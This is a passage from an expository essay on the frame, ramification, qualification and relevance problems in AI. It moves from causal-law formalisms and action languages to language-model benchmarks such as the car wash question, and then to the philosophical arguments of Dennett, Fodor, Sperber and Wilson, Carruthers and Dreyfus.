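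Causal laws also handle Raphael's stacked boxes. We need the law on(x, y) ∧ at(y, p) ⇒ at(x, p), and another by which being in one place causes a box not to be anywhere else. When the robot pushes B1 to C, B2, the box on top, moves with it. The outcome in which B2 falls off and stays behind fails the test because nothing causes B2 to fall. The same two laws cover a stack of any height.

Peter Grünwald objected in an online discussion that it is unclear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. McCain answered that prediction and planning require only the conditions under which a fact has some cause. Suppose one switch controls lights A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, but that cause is not A. The law "A ⇒ B" is therefore acceptable and gives correct predictions. However, McCain conceded that it could give the wrong explanation that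 B is on because A is on. The approach can therefore leave causation undefined only for tasks that don't require explanations.

Whoever writes the laws must still choose their direction. For a seesaw with ends A and B, four laws seem natural: A being up causes B to be down, A being down causes B to be up, and the same two with A and B swapped. With these laws, the seesaw may tip over while everyone is waiting, because in the new state each end's position accounts for the other's. McCain avoids this circle with a single law, which states that there is always a cause for the two ends being in opposite positions. Lowering A then raises B, and waiting changes nothing.

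### Compiling the rules into axioms

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, showed how to turn many such rules into ordinary successor state axioms. Her main example is the water supply of a power plant. If the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank. When someone turns on the pump, a policy of minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters, the power fails, or the pump breaks. McIlraith observes that whoever wrote the rule indicated the correct outcome by putting "water enters" on the right-hand side. She therefore assumes that a fluent changes only through its effect axioms and the rules that have it on the right-hand side.

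We can apply her method to the suitcase. If flipping a latch reverses its position, then:

up(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = flip(x) ∧ ¬up(x, s)) ∨ (up(x, s) ∧ a ≠ flip(x))

The case is open after an action if both latches are then up, or if it was already open and the action was not closing it:

open(do(a, s)) ↔ (up(L1, do(a, s)) ∧ up(L2, do(a, s))) ∨ (open(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

The right-hand side still mentions the new situation, so we replace each *up* with the right-hand side of its own axiom. For the action of flipping L1, the result simplifies to:

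open(do(flip(L1), s)) ↔ (¬up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s)) ∨ open(s)

A program can now use regression as before. (We also need a precondition that nobody can close the case while both latches are up.) The substitution ends because *open* depends on *up* but not the reverse. McIlraith's method requires that there be no circular dependencies, which excludes the seesaw and explains the "sometimes" in her title. She also showed that circumscription with suitable priorities yields the same axioms, and that without indirect effects they are the same as Reiter's.

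Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, built a program that takes direct effects and causal rules from the user and produces both successor state axioms and add and delete lists. One of Lin's rules is that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is, so the user can describe driving without mentioning packages. The program must first replace all variables with particular names, so it can handle only a finite list of objects. It also relies on the user to supply exact preconditions and avoid contradictory effects.

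### Fluents that do not persist

The inertia default is wrong for some fluents. McCain describes two gears, each with its own motor, that someone can connect or disconnect. A gear turns if its motor is on or if it is connected to a turning gear. Otherwise friction stops it, so switching off a disconnected gear's motor is enough to stop the gear. McCain treats *connected* as inertial but *turning* as *momentary*, meaning it becomes false unless something keeps it true.

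Other changes continue without further action. In a row of dominoes, tipping the first eventually brings down the last. McCain's law treats a domino's fall, rather than its being down, as the cause of the next fall. If a domino is up at time t and down at t + 1, the next one is down at t + 2. If being down were the cause, nobody could stand the dominoes up again in reverse order, because each would immediately fall.

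*Action languages* let users specify such differences in a description. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced the first of them, called A, in 1993. It has statements such as "shoot causes ¬alive if loaded", and its definition determines the next state by applying the listed effects and leaving everything else unchanged. Every fluent in A is therefore inertial, so users do not declare which ones are. A was useful as a standard of comparison. In 1993 Kartha proved that translations from A into the formalisms of Pednault, Reiter and Baker give exactly the right conclusions.

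Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz's later language C has explicit declarations. For the suitcase, we write that all three fluents and their negations are inertial. For the gears, we leave out *turning* but may include its negation. McCain expresses such a declaration as a causal law about times:

f(t) ∧ f(t + 1) ⇒ f(t + 1)

This law means only that if f was true and still is, its persistence needs no other cause, though the law looks circular. McCain's theory requires a cause for every fact, so a fluent without this law can stay true only if something else causes it to be true.

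### Uncertain outcomes and simultaneous actions

A similar law describes a coin toss. If someone tosses a coin and it lands heads, that outcome counts as caused, and likewise for tails. Both outcomes then pass the test, including the one in which the coin changes sides. In one of Reiter's examples, someone drops a block on a table painted black and white. The block may land on black, on white or across a boundary, but minimizing change rules out the boundary because touching one color is a smaller change than touching two. McCain's laws allow all three outcomes.

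Whether an action's effects are uncertain depends partly on how we describe it. Lin (1996), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, argued that there is no absolute line between determinate and indeterminate actions. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of shutting down a computer. An ordinary user may have to model this as an action that leaves the computer either off or still on. An expert who knows when a shutdown fails can model it with one definite outcome in each state. If we know how often shutdowns fail, we can instead assign probabilities, such as 0.9 for off and 0.1 for on.

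Simultaneous actions can have effects that neither action has alone. If someone raises one side of a bowl of soup, the soup spills, but raising both sides together keeps the bowl level. Earlier formalisms listed spilling as an effect of raising either side, then canceled it when both actions happened at once. McCain lists only what each action does to its own side of the bowl. He adds a law that soup spills when one side is up and the other is not, which gives the right result in both cases.

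Some conflicts between actions also follow from the laws. Nobody can raise and lower the same side at once, because the effects contradict each other. A robot with one arm cannot raise both sides at once either, but the laws about soup don't imply this, so whoever writes the laws has to add it.

### What stops an action

Causal laws can also imply preconditions that nobody wrote explicitly. In McCain's version of the Yale story, Fred is a turkey, and being dead causes him not to walk. Suppose Fred is dead and the action is to entice him to walk, where "entice" means that the attempt succeeds. He must be alive to walk, but enticing him does not cause him to be alive. No next state passes the test, so the action is impossible. If the causal law were replaced with the plain constraint "if Fred is walking, he is alive", then under minimal change, enticing him to walk would bring him back to life.

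The same constraint can produce either an indirect effect or a precondition, and whoever writes the axioms must choose which. In an example from Lin and Reiter, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, and the second block is already yellow. If we write the decree as a causal law, painting the first block yellow makes the second one lose its color. If we write it as a restriction on possible states, nobody can paint the first block yellow. McIlraith puts this second kind of restriction into the precondition axioms. In the power plant, for instance, the pump cannot be on while someone is filling the tank by hand, so turning it on requires that nobody is filling the tank that way.

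This solves a part of the qualification problem that resembles the solved part of the frame problem. Given a list of restrictions, we can derive each action's preconditions instead of writing them separately. But no such list would be complete for McCarthy's telephone call.

McCarthy's default is that nothing prevents an action unless the facts require it. Thielscher showed in the 1990s that this default also needs causation. Turning the key normally starts a car, but not if there is a potato in the tailpipe. Suppose someone puts one there. If we just minimize obstacles, the program may conclude that the person failed to insert the potato for no reason, since this avoids an obstacle to starting the car. As in the Yale shooting problem, the program avoids one abnormality by assuming another. Thielscher's solution is to assume away only obstacles that nothing in the story has caused.

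The program also has to work out what is true after an action fails. The test for next states gives no outcome for an impossible action, but a robot that tries and fails to start a car has still done something. McCain distinguishes enticing Fred from attempting to entice him, and an attempt is a separate action with its own effects. Someone would have to describe those effects for every action that can fail and, where it matters, for every way it can fail. The qualification problem is therefore less fully solved than the frame problem, although the same methods help with both.

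### "More-or-less solved"

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, Shanahan judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved". He says a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. Causal laws handle three of these in the examples above, and the event calculus has an extension for continuous change, such as water rising in a sink. Different research groups also arrived at similar remedies. The predicate *Occlude* exempts a fluent from the inertia default at a particular moment. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* describes Lin's causal predicate and the way he minimizes it as "virtually analogous" to this device.

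The verdict is right about the problem of stating non-effects briefly, but it does not mean that one method does everything. McIlraith's cannot handle circular dependencies, and Lin's program needs a finite list of objects. More importantly, all these solutions start from a description someone has already written. McCain's test assumes that the causal laws account for everything that has a cause. If a law is missing, the inertia default leads the program to a false conclusion, as with the spoon in the robot's teacup. Without the default, the program would at least have drawn no conclusion.

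The author must also choose suitable fluents and work out which to declare inertial, since the formalism can express the right declarations but does not identify them. Suppose a coin can lie heads up, lie tails up or stand on its edge, and we describe it with the fluents *heads* and *tails*. We should declare *heads*, *tails* and "neither" inertial, since each describes one position in which the coin can stay. But we should not declare "not tails" inertial, because it is true both of a coin on its edge and of one lying heads up. If the coin moved from one of these positions to the other, inertia would wrongly explain why "not tails" was still true.

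### Tests on language models

Language models can answer questions about actions described in ordinary English, without anyone translating the description into logic. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests how well they do this. It takes eight domains from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and driving trucks, and uses an answer set solver to compute what is true after each action. The test set has 3,498 questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Of these questions, 2,195 are true-or-false, and the rest ask for free answers, such as a list of everything now true of a certain ball.

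OpenAI's GPT-4o gave correct free answers to about 60% of the questions after one action and 57% after 19 actions. On questions about the properties of a single object, its accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. The models' accuracy on facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected, also declined as the sequences grew longer. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked these facts because no action mentioned them. The models still usually got such facts right, unlike a logical program without frame axioms.

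Handa and colleagues then added rules with indirect effects. For instance, a block is "clear" if nothing is on it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can therefore make another stable, even though the description of the move mentions neither property. GPT-4o answered none of the free-answer questions correctly and often left out the new properties. The researchers suspect that it relied on the original versions of these well-known domains, which it may have seen in training. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 18.4%.

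These scores are low partly because a single omission makes a free answer wrong. On true-or-false questions with indirect effects, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-4o averaged 57% to 81% and o1-preview 71% to 86%, depending on the length of the sequence. The samples were also very small. Judging by the reported standard errors, o1-preview's 18.4% represents 7 correct answers out of 38.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, improved the results by changing the procedure. A language model first extracts the initial state and the list of actions from the question. It then receives one action at a time, checks whether the action is possible, and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, it answers the question from the last state alone. On questions about the effects of actions in the benchmark's Mystery domain, this raised GPT-4o's score from 46% to 91% and DeepSeek-v3's from 52%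 to 100%.

The procedure resembles STRIPS, except that the model has to copy the unchanged facts itself. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the procedure than without it. In a domain about a robot carrying balls, for example, its score on effects fell from 85% to 60%. Wu and Liu relate the models' errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. They wrote the preconditions and effects of each action into the prompt in English, so their method still depends on someone listing them.

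The models in these two studies all date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so their scores do not show how well current models track indirect effects. The change from ordinary chat models to reasoning models seems to matter particularly when the words are unfamiliar. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the scores of models trained only to follow instructions drop to almost zero on a blocks world in which every action and property has a misleading name. The paper investigates whether reasoning models cope by gradually building new internal representations of the renamed actions as they work through a problem. If they do, they are learning what each action does from the stated rules and need not rely on its name.

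## How a mind finds what is relevant

The planning questions in these benchmarks came with the facts needed to answer them and few others, but people rarely get that help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), considers what he has to know to make a midnight snack. He knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear explosion. He estimates that people know trillions of such things, and he makes his sandwich without thinking about nearly any of them. Yet if someone told him the turkey was poisoned, he would change his plan. The *relevance problem* is to explain how a mind or a program finds the facts that bear on a decision without examining everything it knows.

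### Dennett's three robots

Dennett introduces the problem with a story about a robot called R1. Its spare battery and a time bomb are on a wagon in a room. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and does so. It has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but fails to conclude that the bomb will come out too.

The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of an action before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes just as the robot starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

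The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

Dennett's robot R1 failed to infer that pulling a wagon out of a room would also bring out the bomb sitting on it. Dennett blames the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its description lists. A causal law that objects on the wagon move with it, like the one for Raphael's stacked boxes, would have saved R1.

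R1D1 can draw all such conclusions but has no way to select the relevant ones. The inertia default would spare it the proof about the walls, because a program can leave unchanged facts alone. But the default wouldn't exclude the turning of the wheels, which is a real effect of pulling the wagon, even though it is irrelevant to saving the robot's battery.

R2D1 can tell what matters, but only by going through all the implications. Dennett quotes Minsky making a similar point about classical logic. Because classical logic is monotonic, adding axioms about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems about their irrelevance.

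The logical frame problem is the separate question of how to describe an action without writing out all its non-effects. A robot with successor state axioms could use regression to answer the question "Will the bomb be outside?", but something has to make it ask about the bomb. Someone could therefore solve the logical problem completely and still build R1D1. Conversely, a robot that stores no sentences needs no frame axioms, but it still has to respond to the bomb and ignore the walls.

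Better knowledge would not help R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it has the correct probability of every effect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.5 that the door opens inward, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the probability about the bomb in time. Dennett writes that a "walking encyclopedia" will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right facts about cliffs when it needs them. He concludes that the relevance problem is separate from the problem of induction, which concerns what to believe given the evidence.

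One remedy of the time was to give programs stereotypes of familiar situations, such as Minsky's frames or Roger Schank's scripts. Such a program checks certain features of a situation and treats the rest as normal. Dennett thought this worked well while the world matched the stereotype. When it didn't, the program behaved like an insect repeating a fixed routine, whereas people can fall back on a deeper understanding.

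He was also unsure that default logic or circumscription described anything that happens in a brain. He suspected that they were "cognitive wheels", elegant technology that biology does not use, just as animals do not have wheels. He accepted that they might still clarify what any solution has to achieve.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor did much to establish the theory that thinking is computation, and then argued that the theory could not explain the most important kind of thinking. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he divided the mind into modules and a central system. Modules handle such things as vision and hearing, and each can use only the information in its own database. The central system decides what to believe and what to do. His argument, which he developed further in 2000, has three premises and a conclusion:

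1. In deciding what to believe, the central system can draw on anything the person knows.
2. How much a belief matters depends on the person's whole body of beliefs.
3. A computation responds only to local features of the representations it works on, such as the symbols in a sentence and their order.
4. So computation cannot explain how the central system works.

Fodor took the first two premises from the way scientists confirm hypotheses. Dietrich and Fields (1995) explain his terms for them in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*. Confirmation is *isotropic* because evidence may come from any field, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy". It is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for one hypothesis depends on the support for all the others.

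Fodor used a trip to Chicago to illustrate the conflict between the second and third premises. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins a plan to sail there but does not affect a plan to drive. The sentence "no wind tomorrow" has the same local features in both cases, so he asked how a computation that responds only to those features could register the difference.

He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". If any fact might matter, a robot that stops before it has considered them all cannot be sure that it hasn't missed something important. (He separately attacked the inertia default with an invented property, being a "fridgeon".)

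### Whether people consider everything

The usual objection to the first premise is that people don't meet its standard. McDermott pointed out that people often overlook consequences they could have worked out. A novice chess player can see the whole board and still miss the move that loses the game. If we ask only that a robot do as well as a person, it can follow the "sleeping dog" strategy of leaving its beliefs alone unless it has a reason to revise them, and sometimes be wrong.

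Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, go further and deny that considering all the relevant evidence is a sensible ideal. Suppose you have invited Granny to dinner. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so you decide to cook that. You may also have heard her say that nobody can find good veal any more, but it doesn't come to mind. Your choice is still reasonable, because searching your memory for everything she has said about food would take far too long. If rationality required that search, it would be hard to see why it did not also require searching libraries and other people's memories.

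For Sperber and Wilson, information is more relevant the more it changes what you believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. If you have a lottery ticket, "you have won $500" is more relevant than "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells you more. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that states the amount as a puzzle about square roots.

The mind cannot compare all the facts it might consider, because that would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This works because evolution and learning have made important things easy to notice, such as sudden noises and our own children. When we see a snake, we remember facts about snakes. People always have several trains of thought competing for their attention, and they stop following one when another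 seems more worthwhile.

Fodor replied to arguments of this kind that pointing out human limits does not explain where the limits fall. R1's reasoning was limited too, and it failed to consider what its action would do to the bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and refers to Sheldon Chow's *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (2013), which separates several versions of the problem that people often confuse. Separating them matters for judging Sperber and Wilson's account. They have a good answer to when a mind may stop, which is that it need not have considered everything. But their answer to how it starts in the right place depends on a memory that already brings up the right facts, and they admit that they have no theory of memory of their own.

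Dietrich and Fields argue that no computer could be both isotropic and Quinean, because we usually can't tell in advance which facts will be relevant. If we could, we would already know which facts bear on curing AIDS. They argue that the same is true of any physical system, including a brain. They conclude, against Fodor, that people are not isotropic and Quinean either, and that cognitive scientists should stop measuring intelligence against ideal rationality.

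Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, also thinks the comparison with science makes the problem look harder than it is. Scientists work together, write things down and change their minds over months, years or sometimes centuries, while a person deciding what to do has seconds or minutes and no help. An account of individual thinking therefore doesn't have to explain how someone could do alone what a whole science does.

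### Whether computation is too local

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, find a mistake in the step from the second and third premises to the conclusion. Fodor's detailed version of the argument concerns the "simplicity" of a belief, and they reconstruct it roughly as follows:

- The simplicity of a belief is whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory or plan that we add it to.
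- If simplicity were a fixed feature of the belief, the belief would have to complicate every plan by the same amount.
- But the belief that there will be no wind complicates one plan a great deal and another hardly at all.
- So simplicity is not a fixed feature, and computations, which respond only to fixed features, cannot make use of it.

The second step contradicts the first. By Fodor's own definition, a single property determines both the large complication in one plan and the small one in the other. A fixed property can therefore have different effects in different contexts.

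In Fodor's own example, the sentence "John loves Mary" always adds three words to a text, but whether the total becomes odd or even depends on how many words the text already had. Ludwig and Schneider add that a gram of matter makes little difference to the moon but could make a great difference to a star on the brink of collapse. In the same way, a program can represent "no wind tomorrow" identically in both plans, even though the lack of wind upsets only the plan that involves a sailing boat.

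This is a good reply to the claim that computation could not *in principle* be sensitive to context. Ludwig and Schneider regard whether thinking is computation as an empirical question, and they do not claim to have shown that it is. They also note that the relevance problem remains. A program that has already retrieved both "no wind" and "sail to Chicago" can work out the consequence, but a program with millions of beliefs still has to find those two quickly.

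### Modules and workspaces

Carruthers argues that any process that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations. So, to explain how a mind could find what is relevant, he proposes that it consists largely or entirely of modules. A module may accept any thought as input, as long as it consults only a small database while processing it.

The difficulty is then explaining how people combine ideas from different areas, such as a thought about horses and one about a landslide. Carruthers suggests that they do this through language. Suppose one module produces "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another produces "The toy is by the blue wall". The language system can merge these into a sentence about a long blue wall. The person hears the sentence in inner speech, and all the modules receive it as new input and can draw further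 conclusions from it.

This explains how a mind could represent a combined thought, but not why it combines those two sentences rather than two others. With many modules producing sentences, the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Carruthers presents his proposal as a sketch and says a full solution would require a working computational model of the human mind.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the brain uses a *global workspace*. Many specialist processes work in parallel, and whatever enters the workspace is available to them all. Each process checks whether it has anything to contribute, so no central process has to examine everything. In Dennett's story, the plan to pull the wagon could activate a process for dangerous objects without activating the one for colors. The robot would not have to list what was irrelevant, as R2D1 did.

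Parallel search helps explain how a mind can find relevant information quickly, but it does less to explain how the mind judges what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with a search engine, which needs only a fraction of a second to find every web page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". Someone still has to realize that bananas and mandolins are the things to search for. Each specialist must also work out what to search for, on a smaller scale, and the workspace needs a way to choose among specialists that all have something to contribute.

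### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that rules could never capture relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that looks at a picture. To recognize two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must pick out the hair and the outline from the shadows, and these features are relevant only in a scene where one expects faces, such as a room in a house. But the program must recognize that scene from its relevant features too, and these depend on a still broader context, so the regress continues and the program never gets started.

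Wheeler considers several possible solutions. A program could use rules of thumb to select information, but it would need further rules to decide which rules of thumb suit the situation. It would also have to retrieve a stored fact before it could determine whether the fact was relevant. Appealing to human limits raises the same difficulty. If people choose their shortcuts to suit the context, we have to explain how they recognize the context. If they use the same shortcuts everywhere, nothing ensures that those shortcuts leave out only the irrelevant facts.

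Following Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus blamed the frame problem on the assumption that a mind starts with meaningless data and then adds significance. Heidegger observed that we hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that hearing a "pure noise" takes an artificial state of mind. On this view, people are always in some situation that matters to them, so they never have to work out their context from scratch. Dreyfus claimed that AI based on Heidegger's ideas "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur" (quoted in Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*).

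Wheeler agrees with much of this but points out that it does not explain how a physical mechanism could always be in a context. He turns for an explanation to *situated robotics*, in which researchers build robots that keep sensing their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal model. His main example is Barbara Webb's robot cricket.

A female cricket finds a mate by moving toward the song of a male of her species. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, and she turns that way. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect her eardrums to her movements. They respond only to the rhythm of her species' song, so other sounds don't make her turn, and she doesn't have to identify a sound and then decide whether it is relevant. Wheeler concludes that context is built into the mechanism.

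Dreyfus wrote that the robots of Rodney Brooks, who pioneered this approach, "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Wheeler accepts that acting well within a context is a different task from moving between an open-ended number of contexts. He thinks that special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's can do the first. For the second, he suggests a system in which a great many parts continuously influence each other, so that no part has a fixed role. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of stable patterns of activity, and that new input can push the brain into one of them.

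The cricket does show how a regress can end. Dreyfus's argument assumes that a system must apply a rule to find out which rule to apply, but a mechanism that just responds doesn't need one. However, evolution determined in advance what would be relevant to the cricket, and the cricket only has to respond to one song. Wheeler and Dreyfus say much less about how a system could respond appropriately to situations that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for.

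### Replies from AI researchers

Some AI researchers thought the philosophers had changed the subject. Hayes wrote in 1987 that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (also quoted in Gryz 2013, *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). Dennett had been more careful, apologizing to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term and noting that Hayes himself called the broader problem "the whole pudding".

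In February 1985, McCarthy responded to a draft of Dennett's essay in a set of notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. He wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow question and give the wider one another name, and he liked McDermott's suggestion, the "prediction problem". He considered the narrow problem essentially solved by nonmonotonic reasoning. Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem the following year.

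McCarthy also criticized the image of the walking encyclopedia. An encyclopedia can't walk, because facts do nothing without a mechanism that uses them, and he thought Dennett should have discussed such a mechanism. In the same notes he considered a different regress, from a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps demanding a further justification for a rule of logic. McCarthy thought the other speaker, Achilles, should have answered that he also follows the rule because he is built that way. This answers Dreyfus too, for much the same reason as the cricket example does. A program doesn't need a further rule for choosing which rule to apply when its construction determines what it does next.

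McCarthy agreed with almost everything else in Dennett's essay. He and Hayes objected mainly to the name, and they were right about that, because solving one problem does not solve the other. "Prediction problem" is not ideal either, because relevance also matters in explaining the past or understanding a joke. The wider question is older than the frame problem, since Bar-Hillel raised it against the Advice Taker in 1958.

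### What language models show

Some researchers tried to give machines common sense by writing it down. Gryz describes CYC, a project that began in Texas in 1984 and aimed to enter by hand about 100 million facts, such as that water flows downhill. After six years, the database had over a million facts. Gryz points out that such a collection is useless unless a machine also has a way to apply it.

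Language models acquire both in training, which adjusts a model's numerical weights until it predicts text well. As the model produces each word, it computes how strongly each earlier word in the conversation should influence it. The model has no list of sentences to search, and nobody writes rules for what is relevant to what.

This weakens two of the arguments above. Carruthers expected any process that used everything it knew to face an explosion of combinations. He also thought that networks without separate symbols for each idea were good mainly at recognizing patterns. But many language models use all their weights to produce every word, and the amount of computation hardly depends on the question. A word's influence also varies with the words around it, even though the model calculates that influence by fixed arithmetic, much as one would expect from Ludwig and Schneider's reply to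 Fodor.

A language model produces its next word after a limited amount of computation, whether or not it has used the right facts, so it need not get stuck deliberating like R1D1 and R2D1. The risk is that it will act without taking a relevant fact into account, as R1 did. Some philosophers had argued before language models existed that the frame problem also arises for neural networks, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) still describes it as a philosophical problem that cannot be reduced to a technical one.

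Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether language models can pick out relevant facts. The models played a city guide and received ten facts, including that a car had broken down, an apartment building might collapse, trains were running late and mimosas were in bloom. They had to identify which facts affected a visitor's route to the library and suggest a way there. Then a path was closed, and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum, which made the delays relevant.

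Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models or model versions, and had GPT-4o grade the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Several very small models scored close to zero, often because they gave no answer. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to solve the problem.

The test shows that the better models can judge relevance when asked to sort a list of only ten facts. R2D1's method would have worked too, since it fails only when the list is long. It is harder to recognize that a fact matters when nobody has mentioned it.

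One example is a question that spread online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that nearly every major model failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The car wash question is an example of the relevance problem, though *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls it a clean modern example of the frame problem. Any STRIPS planner would correctly infer that walking leaves the car at home. If its description of washing a car included the precondition that the car is at the car wash, it would never propose walking. The models go wrong because nothing in the question draws attention to that precondition.

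*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures what influences the answer by comparing the probabilities that seven models give to "walk" and "drive" when they answer without reasoning first. Six gave "walk" the higher probability for every wording of the car-wash question. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six got only 9 of 108 prompts right. Hiding the distance moved every model toward "drive", while changing the part about the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects.

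The experiment also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A model's preference for driving should increase with distance for the coffee shop but stay the same for the car wash. Instead, it changed with distance in much the same way in both cases. The need to bring the car made every model somewhat more inclined to drive at all distances, but the models weighed that need against the short walk, when it alone should have determined the answer.

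*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such errors to "salience bias", in which an explicit detail like "50 meters" crowds out an unstated requirement. Sperber and Wilson's strategy of starting with what is easiest to notice would go wrong in the same way. It works when noticeable things tend to matter, but in the car-wash question the most noticeable detail is not the one that matters. A forum post, *The Car Wash Problem*, describes the error in terms closer to Dreyfus's, saying that the models treat a question about car maintenance as one about getting somewhere on foot.

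Making a model reason before it answers can greatly improve its accuracy. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a prompt with structured reasoning steps raised one model's accuracy on the question from 0% to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of reasoning gave 100% accuracy in a 10-line prompt but 0–30% in a 60-line prompt like those companies use in products. The model could evidently work out the answer, but whether it did depended on what else was in the prompt.

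*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) gives evidence that models need more than closer attention to unstated requirements. On its benchmark, which covers many kinds of hidden requirement, none of 14 models exceeded 75% under strict scoring. When the requirement was removed, so that the obvious answer became correct, 12 of the 14 did *worse*, by as much as 39 points. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among those that tended to apply a requirement even when it was absent. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model in *The Model Says Walk* that reliably chose to drive, tended to neglect requirements on the broader benchmark. A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when such a requirement matters.

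According to the paper, the models fail because they can represent a requirement internally without using it to choose an answer. R1 similarly had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but did not use it. One test checks whether a simple classifier can detect from the model's internal activity that the requirement applies. Another checks whether copying in the activity produced by a prompt that states the requirement corrects the answer. Varying how much four reasoning models could reason did not fix the failure. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the method of testing the same question with and without the hidden requirement.

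## Whether assuming that most things stay the same is justified

A program that always considered the relevant facts could still go wrong by assuming that they had not changed. Someone who walks to the shops assumes that the car is still at home, and the inertia default lets a program draw the same conclusion. Whether that conclusion is justified is a separate question from how the program identified the car as relevant or how to write the default in logic.

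The usual justification is that most actions leave most things unchanged, the same observation that led to the frame problem. In the earlier example, each action changed five of 1,000 fluents, so the assumption that a given fluent stays the same after a given action would be correct 99.5% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a bomb to test the assumption that most things stay the same. Painting a chair leaves nearly everything else in the room unchanged, but detonating a bomb there changes most properties of most of the objects. Even the bomb changes almost nothing on the other side of the world, so the proportion of things that stay the same depends on what we choose to count.

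A better reply is that the default applies only when the axioms give no reason for a fluent to change. Its justification therefore depends on whether fluents usually keep their values in those cases, not on whether most fluents do overall. The assumption could hold even for a bomb exploding if the author of the axioms knew a lot about explosives and included the effects. If the author wrote only that bombs make a noise, the program would wrongly conclude that nearby windows were still intact after the explosion.

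The default's reliability therefore depends on the author's knowledge as well as on how stable the world is. Reiter's successor state axioms also depend on the author's knowledge, since they assume that the author has listed every cause of a change. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold".

### Fridgeons

Fodor raised a deeper difficulty in a 1987 essay, *Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

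1. Call every physical particle a *fridgeon* whenever Fodor's fridge is running.
2. While the fridge is off, nothing is a fridgeon. When Fodor switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes one.
3. So flipping one switch changes a property of every particle there is.
4. We can define as many such properties as we like, using the same logical tools that we use to define sensible ones.
5. So "most actions leave most things unchanged" is true only if we leave such properties out, and we need a reason for leaving them out.

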